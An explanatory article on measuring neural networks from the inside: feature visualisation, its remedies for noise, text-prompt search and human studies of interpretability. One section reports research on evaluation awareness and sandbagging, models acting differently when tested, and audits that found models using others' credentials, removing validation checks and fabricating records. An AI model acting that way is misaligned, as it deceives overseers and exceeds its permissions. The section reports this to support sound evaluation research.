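# Measuring neural networks from the inside: feature visualisation, training-data influence, randomisation and model combination

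## What testing inputs and outputs leaves out

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts, rather than from rules that a person writes. Neural networks label photographs, steer robots and, as large language models, write text and run software for users. People mostly judge a network by feeding it chosen inputs and scoring the outputs. Researchers can also measure what happens inside the network, how its training data shaped it, and how it relates to other networks. These methods are newer than input-output testing, and researchers found that some of them did not respond to what they were meant to measure.

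### The parts of a network

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in many networks replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody chose them by hand.

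The activations of one layer are the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit. A direction in this space is a combination of units with fixed weights, such as the first unit minus twice the second. Researchers look for meaning in these combinations as well as in single units.

Training sets the weights. It starts from an initialisation, usually a random draw. The network processes training examples, and a formula called the loss turns its errors into one number, where lower is better. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight: each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope,

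w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where w is the weight, L the loss and η the size of the step, and repeats this many thousands of times or more. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, so it fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. Training that differs only in its seed generally ends at different weights, often with almost the same test score.

### Two networks with one test score

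A network small enough to check by hand shows how much a perfect score can leave out. It takes two pixels, x and y, each black (0) or white (1), and should output 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

Network A has two units, max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), and outputs their sum. Network B also has two units, max(0, x + y) and max(0, x + y − 1), and outputs the first minus twice the second. The weights (1, −2) define a direction in B's activation space. If x and y can each be only black or white, there are four possible inputs, so a tester can try them all.

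| Pixels (x, y) | Activations in A | Activations in B | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks pass every test, but A subtracts one pixel from the other, while B counts white pixels and applies a correction when the count reaches two. Given two matching mid-grey pixels (0.5, 0.5), A correctly outputs 0 and B outputs 1. The activations reveal the difference even without grey inputs. B's activations are identical for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they don't record which pixel was white.

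With two pixels, it is fair to say that the tester should have tried grey. Photographs and long conversations have far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the tester has to guess which ones matter.

Some internal differences don't matter, though. Swapping A's two units, along with their weights, leaves its output unchanged on every possible input. A useful internal measurement would distinguish A from B but give the same result for A before and after the swap.

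### Steinhardt's proposal

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Measuring and forecasting risks*, a call for research proposals on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He compared studying a network through its inputs and outputs to studying an organism through its behaviour alone, which gives only partial insight. Even a good dataset supplies only inputs. He named four further kinds of measurement: visualising a network's features, computing the influence of its training data, randomising networks, and combining networks.

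Feature visualisation computes an input that makes a chosen unit, or mixture of units, respond strongly. An influence calculation estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. In randomisation, the researcher replaces some of the training data or learned parameters with noise and looks at what remains. Model combination includes averaging the weights of two networks, or feeding the output of one network's early layers into the late layers of another. Steinhardt considered all four methods immature, and thought developing them required a better understanding of where each works and fails.

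Steinhardt defines a measurement as "any reproducible quantity or set of quantities" associated with a phenomenon of interest. Examples include accuracy on a benchmark, how often models disagree, how accurately a simple classifier can read some fact from a network's activations, and how well a network withstands inputs altered to fool it. A plot can also be a measurement, such as a graph of accuracy against model width or a learning curve that shows when a network abruptly starts to generalise. So can a set of a few hundred common misconceptions, collected to see how often a model repeats them. The definition excludes single anecdotes, thought experiments, theorems and methods for improving performance. Steinhardt set these limits because researchers had not yet turned many of the most important risks from machine learning into anything they could observe and count.

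This definition is broad enough to include weak instruments. Suppose an engineer asks thousands of people to touch objects and rate their heat, then trains a network to reproduce the ratings. The network's outputs would count as measurements because they are reproducible. The call expressly allows researchers to turn subjective judgements into measurements by employing human raters. A stricter standard takes the thermometer as its model. A thermometer gives one number, which anyone can compare with other readings and use to predict that when a hotter object touches a colder one, the first will cool and the second will warm. Most of the scientific work lay in finding that regularity, and automating people's heat ratings would have skipped that work.

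In his call, Steinhardt asks applicants four questions, about sensitivity, noise, controls and related measures. The thermometer example adds a fifth. All five apply to any method for measuring a network.

1. Is the measurement sensitive to what it claims to measure? Accuracy on the four black-and-white inputs does not move when network B replaces network A, so it is blind to the difference between them. Steinhardt's example of a failure here was the 2018 tests of saliency maps, which score each pixel of an input by how much it supposedly mattered to the output. Specificity is the other half of the requirement: the number should hold still when only irrelevant things change, such as the order of A's units.
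2. How noisy is it? The abstract of Steinhardt's talk *The Science of Measurement in Machine Learning* carries a warning that statistical noise often dominates measures of similarity between networks and of variation on single examples. With the noise under control, he reported, many individual predictions get worse as models grow, even while overall accuracy rises. A single average would hide that.
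3. What does a baseline or control score? A method that does equally well on a network with random weights has not yet detected anything that training put there.
4. Does it agree with related measures? Several quantities can claim to capture the same phenomenon, and if they conflict, at least one of them captures something else.
5. Does it predict something that matters outside itself? Steinhardt's own group had begun to check scores of similarity between networks against how well the networks function.

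Results also depend on the choice of data. Most early work on these methods used image collections, and Steinhardt cautioned that trends on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, often fail to hold on richer collections. Trends on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, often but not always hold on the much larger ImageNet.

### When a model can tell that it is under test

OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations lists several ways a test can go wrong. A system can exploit a shortcut in the scoring, refuse the task, have seen the answers during training, or be given an unsolvable problem. Designing tests more carefully reduces all of these problems. The guidance also lists sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms while showing awareness that it is being evaluated. Sandbagging is harder to prevent through test design because it depends on how well the model can tell a test from real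 use, and more capable models do this better.

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking closed questions about whether each was a test. The paper summarised the answers as an AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

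Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variance in those scores depended on which model wrote the real-use transcripts, which should have had no effect, and that this could change how the models ranked. Using a fixed set of questions also understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. The baseline of 0.5 is also easy to beat. Chats make up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, so on that mix a judge that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60 without reading any of the text. The models still score well above that.

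A second way to measure awareness is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test. This rate does not always rise in newer models. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that the testing firm Apollo Research found such statements in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of the earlier GPT-5.5. The rate alone doesn't show whether the newer model suspects tests less or just writes down its suspicions less often. Li and colleagues treat voiced suspicion as a lower bound on awareness, because models that do not reason in writing voice it less than 1% of the time but do not obviously behave as if they are unaware.

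*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked inside them for signs that they treated audits as tests. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states went through audit transcripts, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema rightly objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of which way the awareness pushed behaviour, or how far. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for it.

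In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour at comparable moments in real use. All six did worse in the test, contrary to the usual fear that models behave better when tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether a model respects warnings and that the real cases came from anonymised logs of the coding tool Codex. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

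The models' guesses about the test's aim seem to have mattered more than their suspicion that they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the aim correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. That is only a correlation, but Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling it the right or the wrong aim moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

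A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the previous version barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, if awareness of being tested can make a model look worse in one test and better in another, no fixed correction to test scores will predict how it behaves in real use.

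### The case for staying with behaviour

Behavioural testing is still useful. Users care whether the code runs and whether the agent deleted the wrong files, and a test can count those outcomes directly. An activation matters to them only if it affects what the system does. Steinhardt granted that studying inputs and outputs had produced clear successes. A comparison of behaviour in two settings also revealed the gap that Hsu and Arnesen reported.

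OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. According to Infobae, fixed tests remain useful for comparing models and catching regressions. The audits found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user. These findings are serious regardless of what the models believed about their situation.

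Testers can also address the fifth question with behavioural tests by making the tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that puts a new model into de-identified conversations from a recent deployment. In related work, OpenAI took roughly 100,000 public conversations, had five of its models write a new final reply to each, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misconduct in those replies with its best estimates of the rates in actual use.

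Making tests more realistic has limits, however. According to Infobae, more capable models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and a setting that convinced one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Rewriting the end of a conversation also leaves traces of the model that wrote the rest. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of conversations and found that the identity of the original model still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance in the scores. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. The company therefore plans to keep some lines of evidence that do not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after release.

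## Computing a picture of what a neuron responds to

Researchers can use feature visualisation to compute an input that strongly activates a chosen unit in a network, rather than guess which inputs matter. Many papers call the unit a neuron and the method activation maximisation. According to Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues proposed the method in 2009. Their early pictures, computed from shallow networks, often contained unnatural artefacts.

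Most later work builds on *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill. It shows pictures for parts of every layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. According to Google Research's blog post announcing the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), early layers detect edges, and later ones combine these into textures, patterns and finally parts of objects.

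A simpler approach is to search a dataset for the photographs that activate a unit most, but photographs also contain things that merely accompany what the unit responds to. If a unit detects beaks and most birds in the dataset stand on grass, its top photographs will be full of grass. An image computed from scratch should contain only what raises the activation.

### Climbing from noise

The computation has four steps.

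1. Fill an image x with random noise.
2. Run the network on it and record f(x), the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Compute the gradient of f(x), this time with one slope per pixel rather than one per weight.
4. Move every pixel a small step uphill, then go back to step 2.

In symbols, step 4 is

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x,

where η is again the step size. Unlike in training, the weights stay frozen and only the image changes.

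Suppose a unit computes 3a + 4b from two inputs a and b. Larger inputs would give ever larger activations, so we allow only inputs of length at most 1 (a² + b² ≤ 1). The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. We start from the random input (0.2, −0.1), where the activation is 0.2. Each step adds 0.1 times the gradient, and we shrink the input back to length 1 whenever it grows longer. The activation rises to 2.7, then 4.89, 4.95 and 4.98, as the input approaches (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. This "picture" describes the unit well because its two values have the same ratio as the weights, 3 to 4.

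Real images need more than a limit on length. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general objective as

x* = argmax over x of [ f(x) − λ · R(x) ].

R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less realistic, and λ sets how much activation to give up for realism. Nobody has a formula for realism, so R is always an approximation. *SALVE* (2025), for example, uses one penalty for large pixel values and another for differences between neighbouring pixels.

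### Why the plain version produces noise

Without a penalty, the activation rises but the image fills with fine static that people can't interpret. The static is high-frequency, meaning that brightness jumps from one pixel to the next, whereas in photographs it mostly changes gradually.

Olah and colleagues did not fully understand the source of the static, but they attributed much of it to how image networks shrink an image. Many layers slide a small window of weights across the image, skipping positions. If the window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls inside two windows, while the pixels between fall inside only one. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at alternate pixels, and each uphill step adds a faint checkerboard to the image.

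The static is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that the same uphill steps can produce both. The static is a real finding about the network, since these inputs do activate the unit, but it explains little about how the network handles photographs.

Researchers have four main remedies.

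**Frequency penalties** discourage high-frequency noise in the image. Total variation, the second part of the penalty in *SALVE*, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Both methods remove real edges along with the noise, which is a problem because many units detect edges. A bilateral filter reduces this problem by smoothing regions while preserving their boundaries.

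Before each step, the program applies small **random shifts, rotations or changes of scale** to the image, so the optimisation raises the average activation over all these versions. A checkerboard that relies on exact pixel positions loses its effect on the neuron when shifted by one pixel, but an ear or a wheel still activates it. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps per image. At each step, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

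**A Fourier parameterisation** represents the image as a sum of waves, from broad swells of brightness to pixel-by-pixel ripples. The program adjusts how much of each wave the image contains, rather than adjusting its pixels, after rescaling the waves so that the fine ripples no longer dominate. This changes the direction of steepest ascent but not which images score highest. It may only speed up the climb, or it may lead to a different peak, and Olah and colleagues had evidence for both. Their images kept improving even when they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the climb was unfinished. Yet with every other remedy switched off, the change of coordinates still seemed to reduce the static.

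**Learned image priors** use a second network trained on real images. In one version, this network is a generator, which turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and gradient ascent adjusts that list. The results are the most lifelike, but it is hard to tell which network a detail comes from. If the picture for a unit shows a dog wearing a collar, the unit may respond to collars, or the generator may tend to put collars on dogs.

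Weak constraints produce images unlike anything the network processes in use. Stronger constraints reduce this problem but bring back accidental associations from the training data, and the strongest constraint is to pick a real photograph.

### Choosing what to maximise

The function f can also measure a group of units, such as a channel or a layer. In an image network, a channel is a set of units that apply the same weights at different positions, so they detect the same pattern in different places. Maximising a channel usually produces that pattern all over the image. Most pictures in the 2017 article show channels. Maximising the squared activations of an entire layer exaggerates whatever that layer already detects, which is how the earlier DeepDream images were made.

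For a classifier, the obvious target is a class such as "ladybird", but there are two numbers to choose from. The network first computes a score for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the score of class i. Suppose there are only two classes and both score 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. Pushing the rival's score down to −2 raises the first class to 0.98 without adding any evidence for it. An image that maximises the probability may therefore show the absence of everything else. Olah and colleagues got better pictures from the scores. They mention the usual explanation, that the climb suppresses rivals, but also suggest that softmax may simply be harder to optimise through.

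The target can also be a direction in activation space, such as the (1, −2) direction in network B. Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, and the resulting picture was a black-and-white mosaic. It is less clear which directions are worth visualising. They found that pictures of random directions often looked meaningful, though less often than pictures of single units. Since a random direction is close to a control, this is a reason to be cautious about relying on a picture because it looks meaningful.

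### Units with several triggers

A different toy unit computes the larger of 3a and 2.9b, again for inputs of length at most 1. Its activation is highest at (1, 0), where it equals 3. The picture therefore shows a but not b, even though the input (0, 1) gives 2.9, or 97% of the maximum. Someone who saw only the picture would conclude that b doesn't affect the unit.

The climb may not even find the best input. The gradient is (3, 0) wherever 3a is larger and (0, 2.9) wherever 2.9b is larger, so a climb that starts from (0.1, 0.2) ends at (0, 1). Repeating the climb from several random starts could reveal both triggers, but only if some starts lead to each.

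Olah and colleagues proposed a more deliberate method: compute several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image they multiplied the activations of every pair of channels at each position and added up the products. This gives a table G of which patterns occur together, wherever in the image they are. The diversity term is

C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b),

where a and b now number the images and the cosine is 1 for two tables with the same proportions. The climb maximises C along with the activations. A simplified version works on the toy unit. Two copies of (1, 0) have a total activation of 6, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) together have 5.9. Subtract half the cosine between the two inputs, and the identical pair drops to 5.5 while the different pair stays at 5.9.

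In GoogLeNet, adding a diversity term corrected at least one wrong interpretation. The single picture for unit 143 of layer mixed4a contained eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. The photographs that activated the unit most strongly supported this interpretation, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, the diversity term can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, and it doesn't separate variants cleanly. One unit responded to many kinds of ball, but its diverse pictures did not separate footballs from golf balls.

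Other units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to unrelated things. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e, for example, responded to cats' faces, foxes' faces and car bodies. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, so several concepts share each unit and each concept corresponds to a combination of units. Olah and colleagues concluded that single units may be the wrong thing to study. Much recent work instead visualises combinations found by sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split activations into more meaningful directions.

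### Deeper networks and real-image statistics

The 2017 recipe worked on GoogLeNet and similar networks of that period. Fel and colleagues found that it failed on deeper networks, however many random transformations they added. They averaged the frequencies in pictures computed from a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and found far more fine detail than in ImageNet photographs. The older networks LeNet and VGG did not have this problem.

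MACO treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). It fixes each magnitude at its average over a set of real photographs, so the optimisation adjusts only the phases. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so the optimisation can still change most of the information a viewer needs. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of quantities to adjust, and the method needs only two random transformations, added noise and cropping.

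Fel and colleagues showed their pictures to six other classifiers. For pictures computed from a ResNet, a common deep image network, these classifiers named the intended class 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier version. When Fel and colleagues removed the noise and cropping from MACO, the class score of its pictures rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the pictures looked less like real images. They concede that a network may rely on features that no natural image has, which a realistic picture would not show.

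*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for an image whose activations throughout the network resemble those of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. The references for a class are 50 random photographs from it, and those for an inner unit are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

The program sorts a channel's activations in the real and computed images before comparing them. Suppose a channel detects stripes, and its activations at four positions in a real image are 0, 4, 1 and 0. In a computed image covered in repeated stripes, they are 5, 5, 0 and 5. Sorted, the lists are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 0, 5, 5, 5. The squared differences are 0, 25, 16 and 1, which average 10.5, and the program changes the computed image to reduce this average. Repetition now raises the average, unless the real images repeat too. Because sorting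 discards positions, the method has only weak control over where features appear. This is consistent with the failures Görgün and colleagues report, including a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure.

For inner units, VITAL also multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the target. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes this estimate by passing the target's activation backwards through the layers and dividing it among the units that contributed. For example, grass behind a bird can activate many channels, but it should get little relevance for a unit that detects beaks. This weighting is meant to remove accidental associations introduced by the reference photographs, but how well it works depends on the accuracy of the relevance estimates.

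Görgün and colleagues compared pictures for the network ResNet50 in two ways. They classified the pictures first with ResNet50 itself and then with CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text.

| Pictures | ResNet50 names the intended class | CLIP names the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier version | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

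MACO does much worse here than in the tests by Fel and colleagues. The two groups used different versions of ResNet, different image sizes and different judges, so the figures do not directly contradict each other, but they show how much a ranking of these methods can depend on the setup.

In a further experiment, Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the references. CLIP's success rate fell to 47.3%, but ResNet50 still classified 99.9% of the pictures as the intended class. By the standard of sensitivity, ResNet50's success rate (the first column) is a poor measure of picture quality, because it did not change when the pictures got visibly worse. Neither column shows whether people learn anything from the pictures. Testing that requires experiments with human observers.

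The results for inner units are more surprising. For 90 units, Görgün and colleagues compared the activations from computed pictures with those from the 50 real images that activated each unit most. They reported the AUC, the chance that a computed picture activates the unit more than one of those real images does. The Fourier version scored 0.31 and MACO 0.26, so pictures from these two methods, which are designed to maximise activation, usually activated a unit less than the photographs did. VITAL scored 0.56. It can also separate some of the unrelated things that activate a unit by grouping the reference patches first. In ResNet50, it showed that one channel responds to burritos and dogs' bodies, and another to mattresses and racing cars.

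Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a single best image is the wrong goal, because the most extreme input is rarely a typical one. They also criticise picking the top photographs, since a small change in the cut-off can swap many of the examples. They propose drawing many images from the distribution

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z,

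where p(x) is how common image x is in nature, s(x) is the activation, β sets how strongly activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images.

For the second toy unit, suppose images of a and images of b are equally common and produce activations of 3 and 2.9. With β = 1, the formula makes an image of a exp(0.1) ≈ 1.11 times as likely as one of b, so about 52 of every 100 samples show a and 48 show b. The samples therefore reveal trigger b, which was missing from the single best picture.

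Zhou and colleagues drew such samples with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps, and steered each step towards higher activation. They applied this method to DINOv3, a recent vision model, and to directions from a type of sparse autoencoder. It has the same problem as earlier learned priors, because p(x) is whatever the diffusion model has learned. Görgün and colleagues also considered diffusion models, but warned that artefacts from the generator could make the pictures less faithful to the network under study.

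### Why text is harder

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Unlike a pixel's brightness, a token can't be changed slightly. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, which a program can adjust gradually to increase a neuron's activation. The resulting list usually falls between those of real tokens, and replacing it with the nearest real token can lose most of the activation. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) recount in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that in 2018 researchers tried smooth approximations of token choice, which failed on the language model BERT but had moderate success on smaller models.

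Thompson and colleagues adapted a method that attackers use to find prompts that make chatbots produce forbidden content. Their objective for a prompt t has the same form as the one for images:

L(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t).

H(t) is the average cross-entropy, which measures how badly a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. H(t) is high for gibberish, so the penalty favours fluent text. No single penalty weight λ suits every unit, so the program uses eight values at once.

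The program starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens. In each round, it computes the gradient for every prompt and uses it to shortlist 512 replacement tokens for each position. The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a token, so the program then tests some replacements directly. It makes 32 copies of each prompt, replaces one token in each copy, runs the model on all 256, and keeps the best for each λ. Because the search often gets stuck, the program restarts from a single prompt every 30 rounds. After 300 rounds, the resulting prompts range from fluent ones with moderate activation to nonsense with very high activation.

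Thompson and colleagues tried this on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion weights. One neuron in layer 10 responded to phrases that introduce examples, including "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also responded to the misspelling "exmaple" and to combinations such as "ie for example", which people hardly ever write, so a search of ordinary text would rarely find such prompts. Even at a fixed, typical level of fluency, the computed prompts gave activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best matches in 500 million tokens of training text.

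Almost all activations above 5 in the "example neuron" came from phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5, and a search for the maximum would miss all of those. Across 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so the outcome also depended heavily on luck. A neuron in layer 3 could not be interpreted at all, because it responded to words for components, to numbered lists and to the word "depending".

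Searching a large body of text sometimes works just as well. Thompson and colleagues chose random directions in activation space and looked for prompts that matched them. When they allowed only reasonably fluent prompts, scanning 100 million tokens of text gave slightly stronger matches than their method did. One run of their method took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor and covered one unit, while a single scan of the text can cover thousands. Computing prompts therefore takes less compute for a handful of units, but scanning takes less for a whole model.

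## Testing whether the pictures tell people how a network behaves

If feature visualisation helps people understand a unit, someone who has seen the unit's pictures should be able to predict how it responds to a new image. Several groups have tested this with human participants since 2020. The pictures help, but photographs that strongly activate the same unit usually help as much or more, and they require no optimisation.

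### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units in a network's inner layers. Each trial used one channel of GoogLeNet. The participant saw nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's activations. The participant had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly, and would be right 50% of the time by guessing. The 18 reference images were either synthetic pictures made with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet. In a control condition, participants saw no reference images.

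The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with image networks. Without reference images, they scored close to chance. The second experiment had 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, and varied how many reference images participants saw.

| Reference images | Score with photographs | Score with synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 9 strong and 9 weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| 9 strong and 9 weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
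| 1 strong, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

These gaps look smaller than they are because participants chose between two options and could guess correctly half the time. If a participant either knows the answer or guesses at random, a score of 82% means knowing it in 64% of trials, and 92% means knowing it in 84%. When participants in the first experiment answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Laypeople did about as well as experts. Units that look especially interpretable in the 2017 article were not significantly easier than random ones, so the selection of flattering examples for publication doesn't seem to be a large problem.

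Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the two images in the middle were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that people mainly want to know how units respond to natural images. A more specific worry is that if a beak detector's top photographs are full of grass, a participant can correctly pick the new photograph with grass in it without noticing the beaks.

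Defenders of feature visualisation have a broader answer, that the pictures are a source of hypotheses for researchers to check by other means. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method would never give a satisfactory understanding on its own. Borowski and colleagues say Olah's later work treats a network as a natural scientist would treat an organism, by studying it at length, making claims about it and keeping those claims until evidence refutes them. A stronger objection to this view than frequent wrong guesses by people who see only the pictures would be that the pictures produce worse hypotheses than a simple search for photographs. The 2020 results point that way, at least for images at the extremes of a unit's range, but they don't settle the question because participants couldn't check a hunch before answering.

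### Covering part of an image

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a follow-up experiment designed to separate what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, placing a 90-pixel square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more, and recognising the grass in a photograph would not help them if the unit responded to a bird's beak.

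The study had 323 crowd workers, plus two of the researchers as an expert comparison. Each of the five main conditions used 50 crowd workers. Random guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

- With no reference images, crowd workers scored 60%.
- With nine synthetic pictures, they scored 67% (the abstract gives 68%).
- With nine photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic pictures, or with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, they scored 66% to 67%.

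Without any help, people chose correctly 60% of the time from the photograph alone. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives about 63%, as does always choosing the copy whose square covers the area with less contrast. People who saw the pictures scored about four points higher than these simple rules. The two researchers, who knew the task well and were motivated to try hard, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

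Synthetic pictures were no worse than photographs this time, but they were supposed to be better because they isolate the cause of a response. Olah and colleagues recommend looking at both kinds of image together, so the most important result for the defenders' reply is that the mixed condition gave no measurable benefit. Still, a crowd worker with nine images and a few seconds per question is a poor stand-in for a researcher who can spend a day on one unit. The task may also have reduced the differences between conditions, because a square of fixed size can miss part of what the unit responds to, and in some trials the two copies had similar activations. Participants tended to do better when the activations differed more.

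### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, a network from the mid-2010s. Larger networks might be easier to understand, because having more units makes superposition less necessary. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with the two-photograph task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights, trained on 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowd workers answered questions about 767 units, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

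With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. Synthetic pictures were again less helpful than photographs, and they seemed to become less helpful as the networks became more accurate. However, synthetic pictures from a ResNet trained to withstand adversarial examples helped people significantly more than those from the ordinary ResNet, which makes sense if the static in such pictures is closely related to adversarial examples. Photographs still helped far more, even for this network.

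The most damaging result came when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with somewhat less extreme photographs in the middle. The earlier photographs had been the strongest and weakest available, while the new ones started with the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic pictures. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do, and nearly everything a network processes in ordinary use lies below that level. People could therefore recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly and still know little about its everyday behaviour.

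A hypothesis about a unit drawn from its most extreme inputs may hold only for extreme inputs. If so, a researcher who tests it on the photographs that activate the unit most will wrongly conclude that it holds in general, so the test has to include ordinary images.

The study tested only single units, and combinations of units might be easier to understand. It also shares researchers and much of its method with the two earlier experiments, so the three are not fully independent. In a separate test on six recent vision models, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) asked people to click on the part of an image where a feature was active and to describe the feature in words. A model's performance did not predict how interpretable its features were.

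### Replacing the human raters

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost around $25,000. They released their data so that others could build an automatic substitute. They also checked whether units were easier to interpret if they responded to one small area of an image or to few images, but neither property predicted the human scores.

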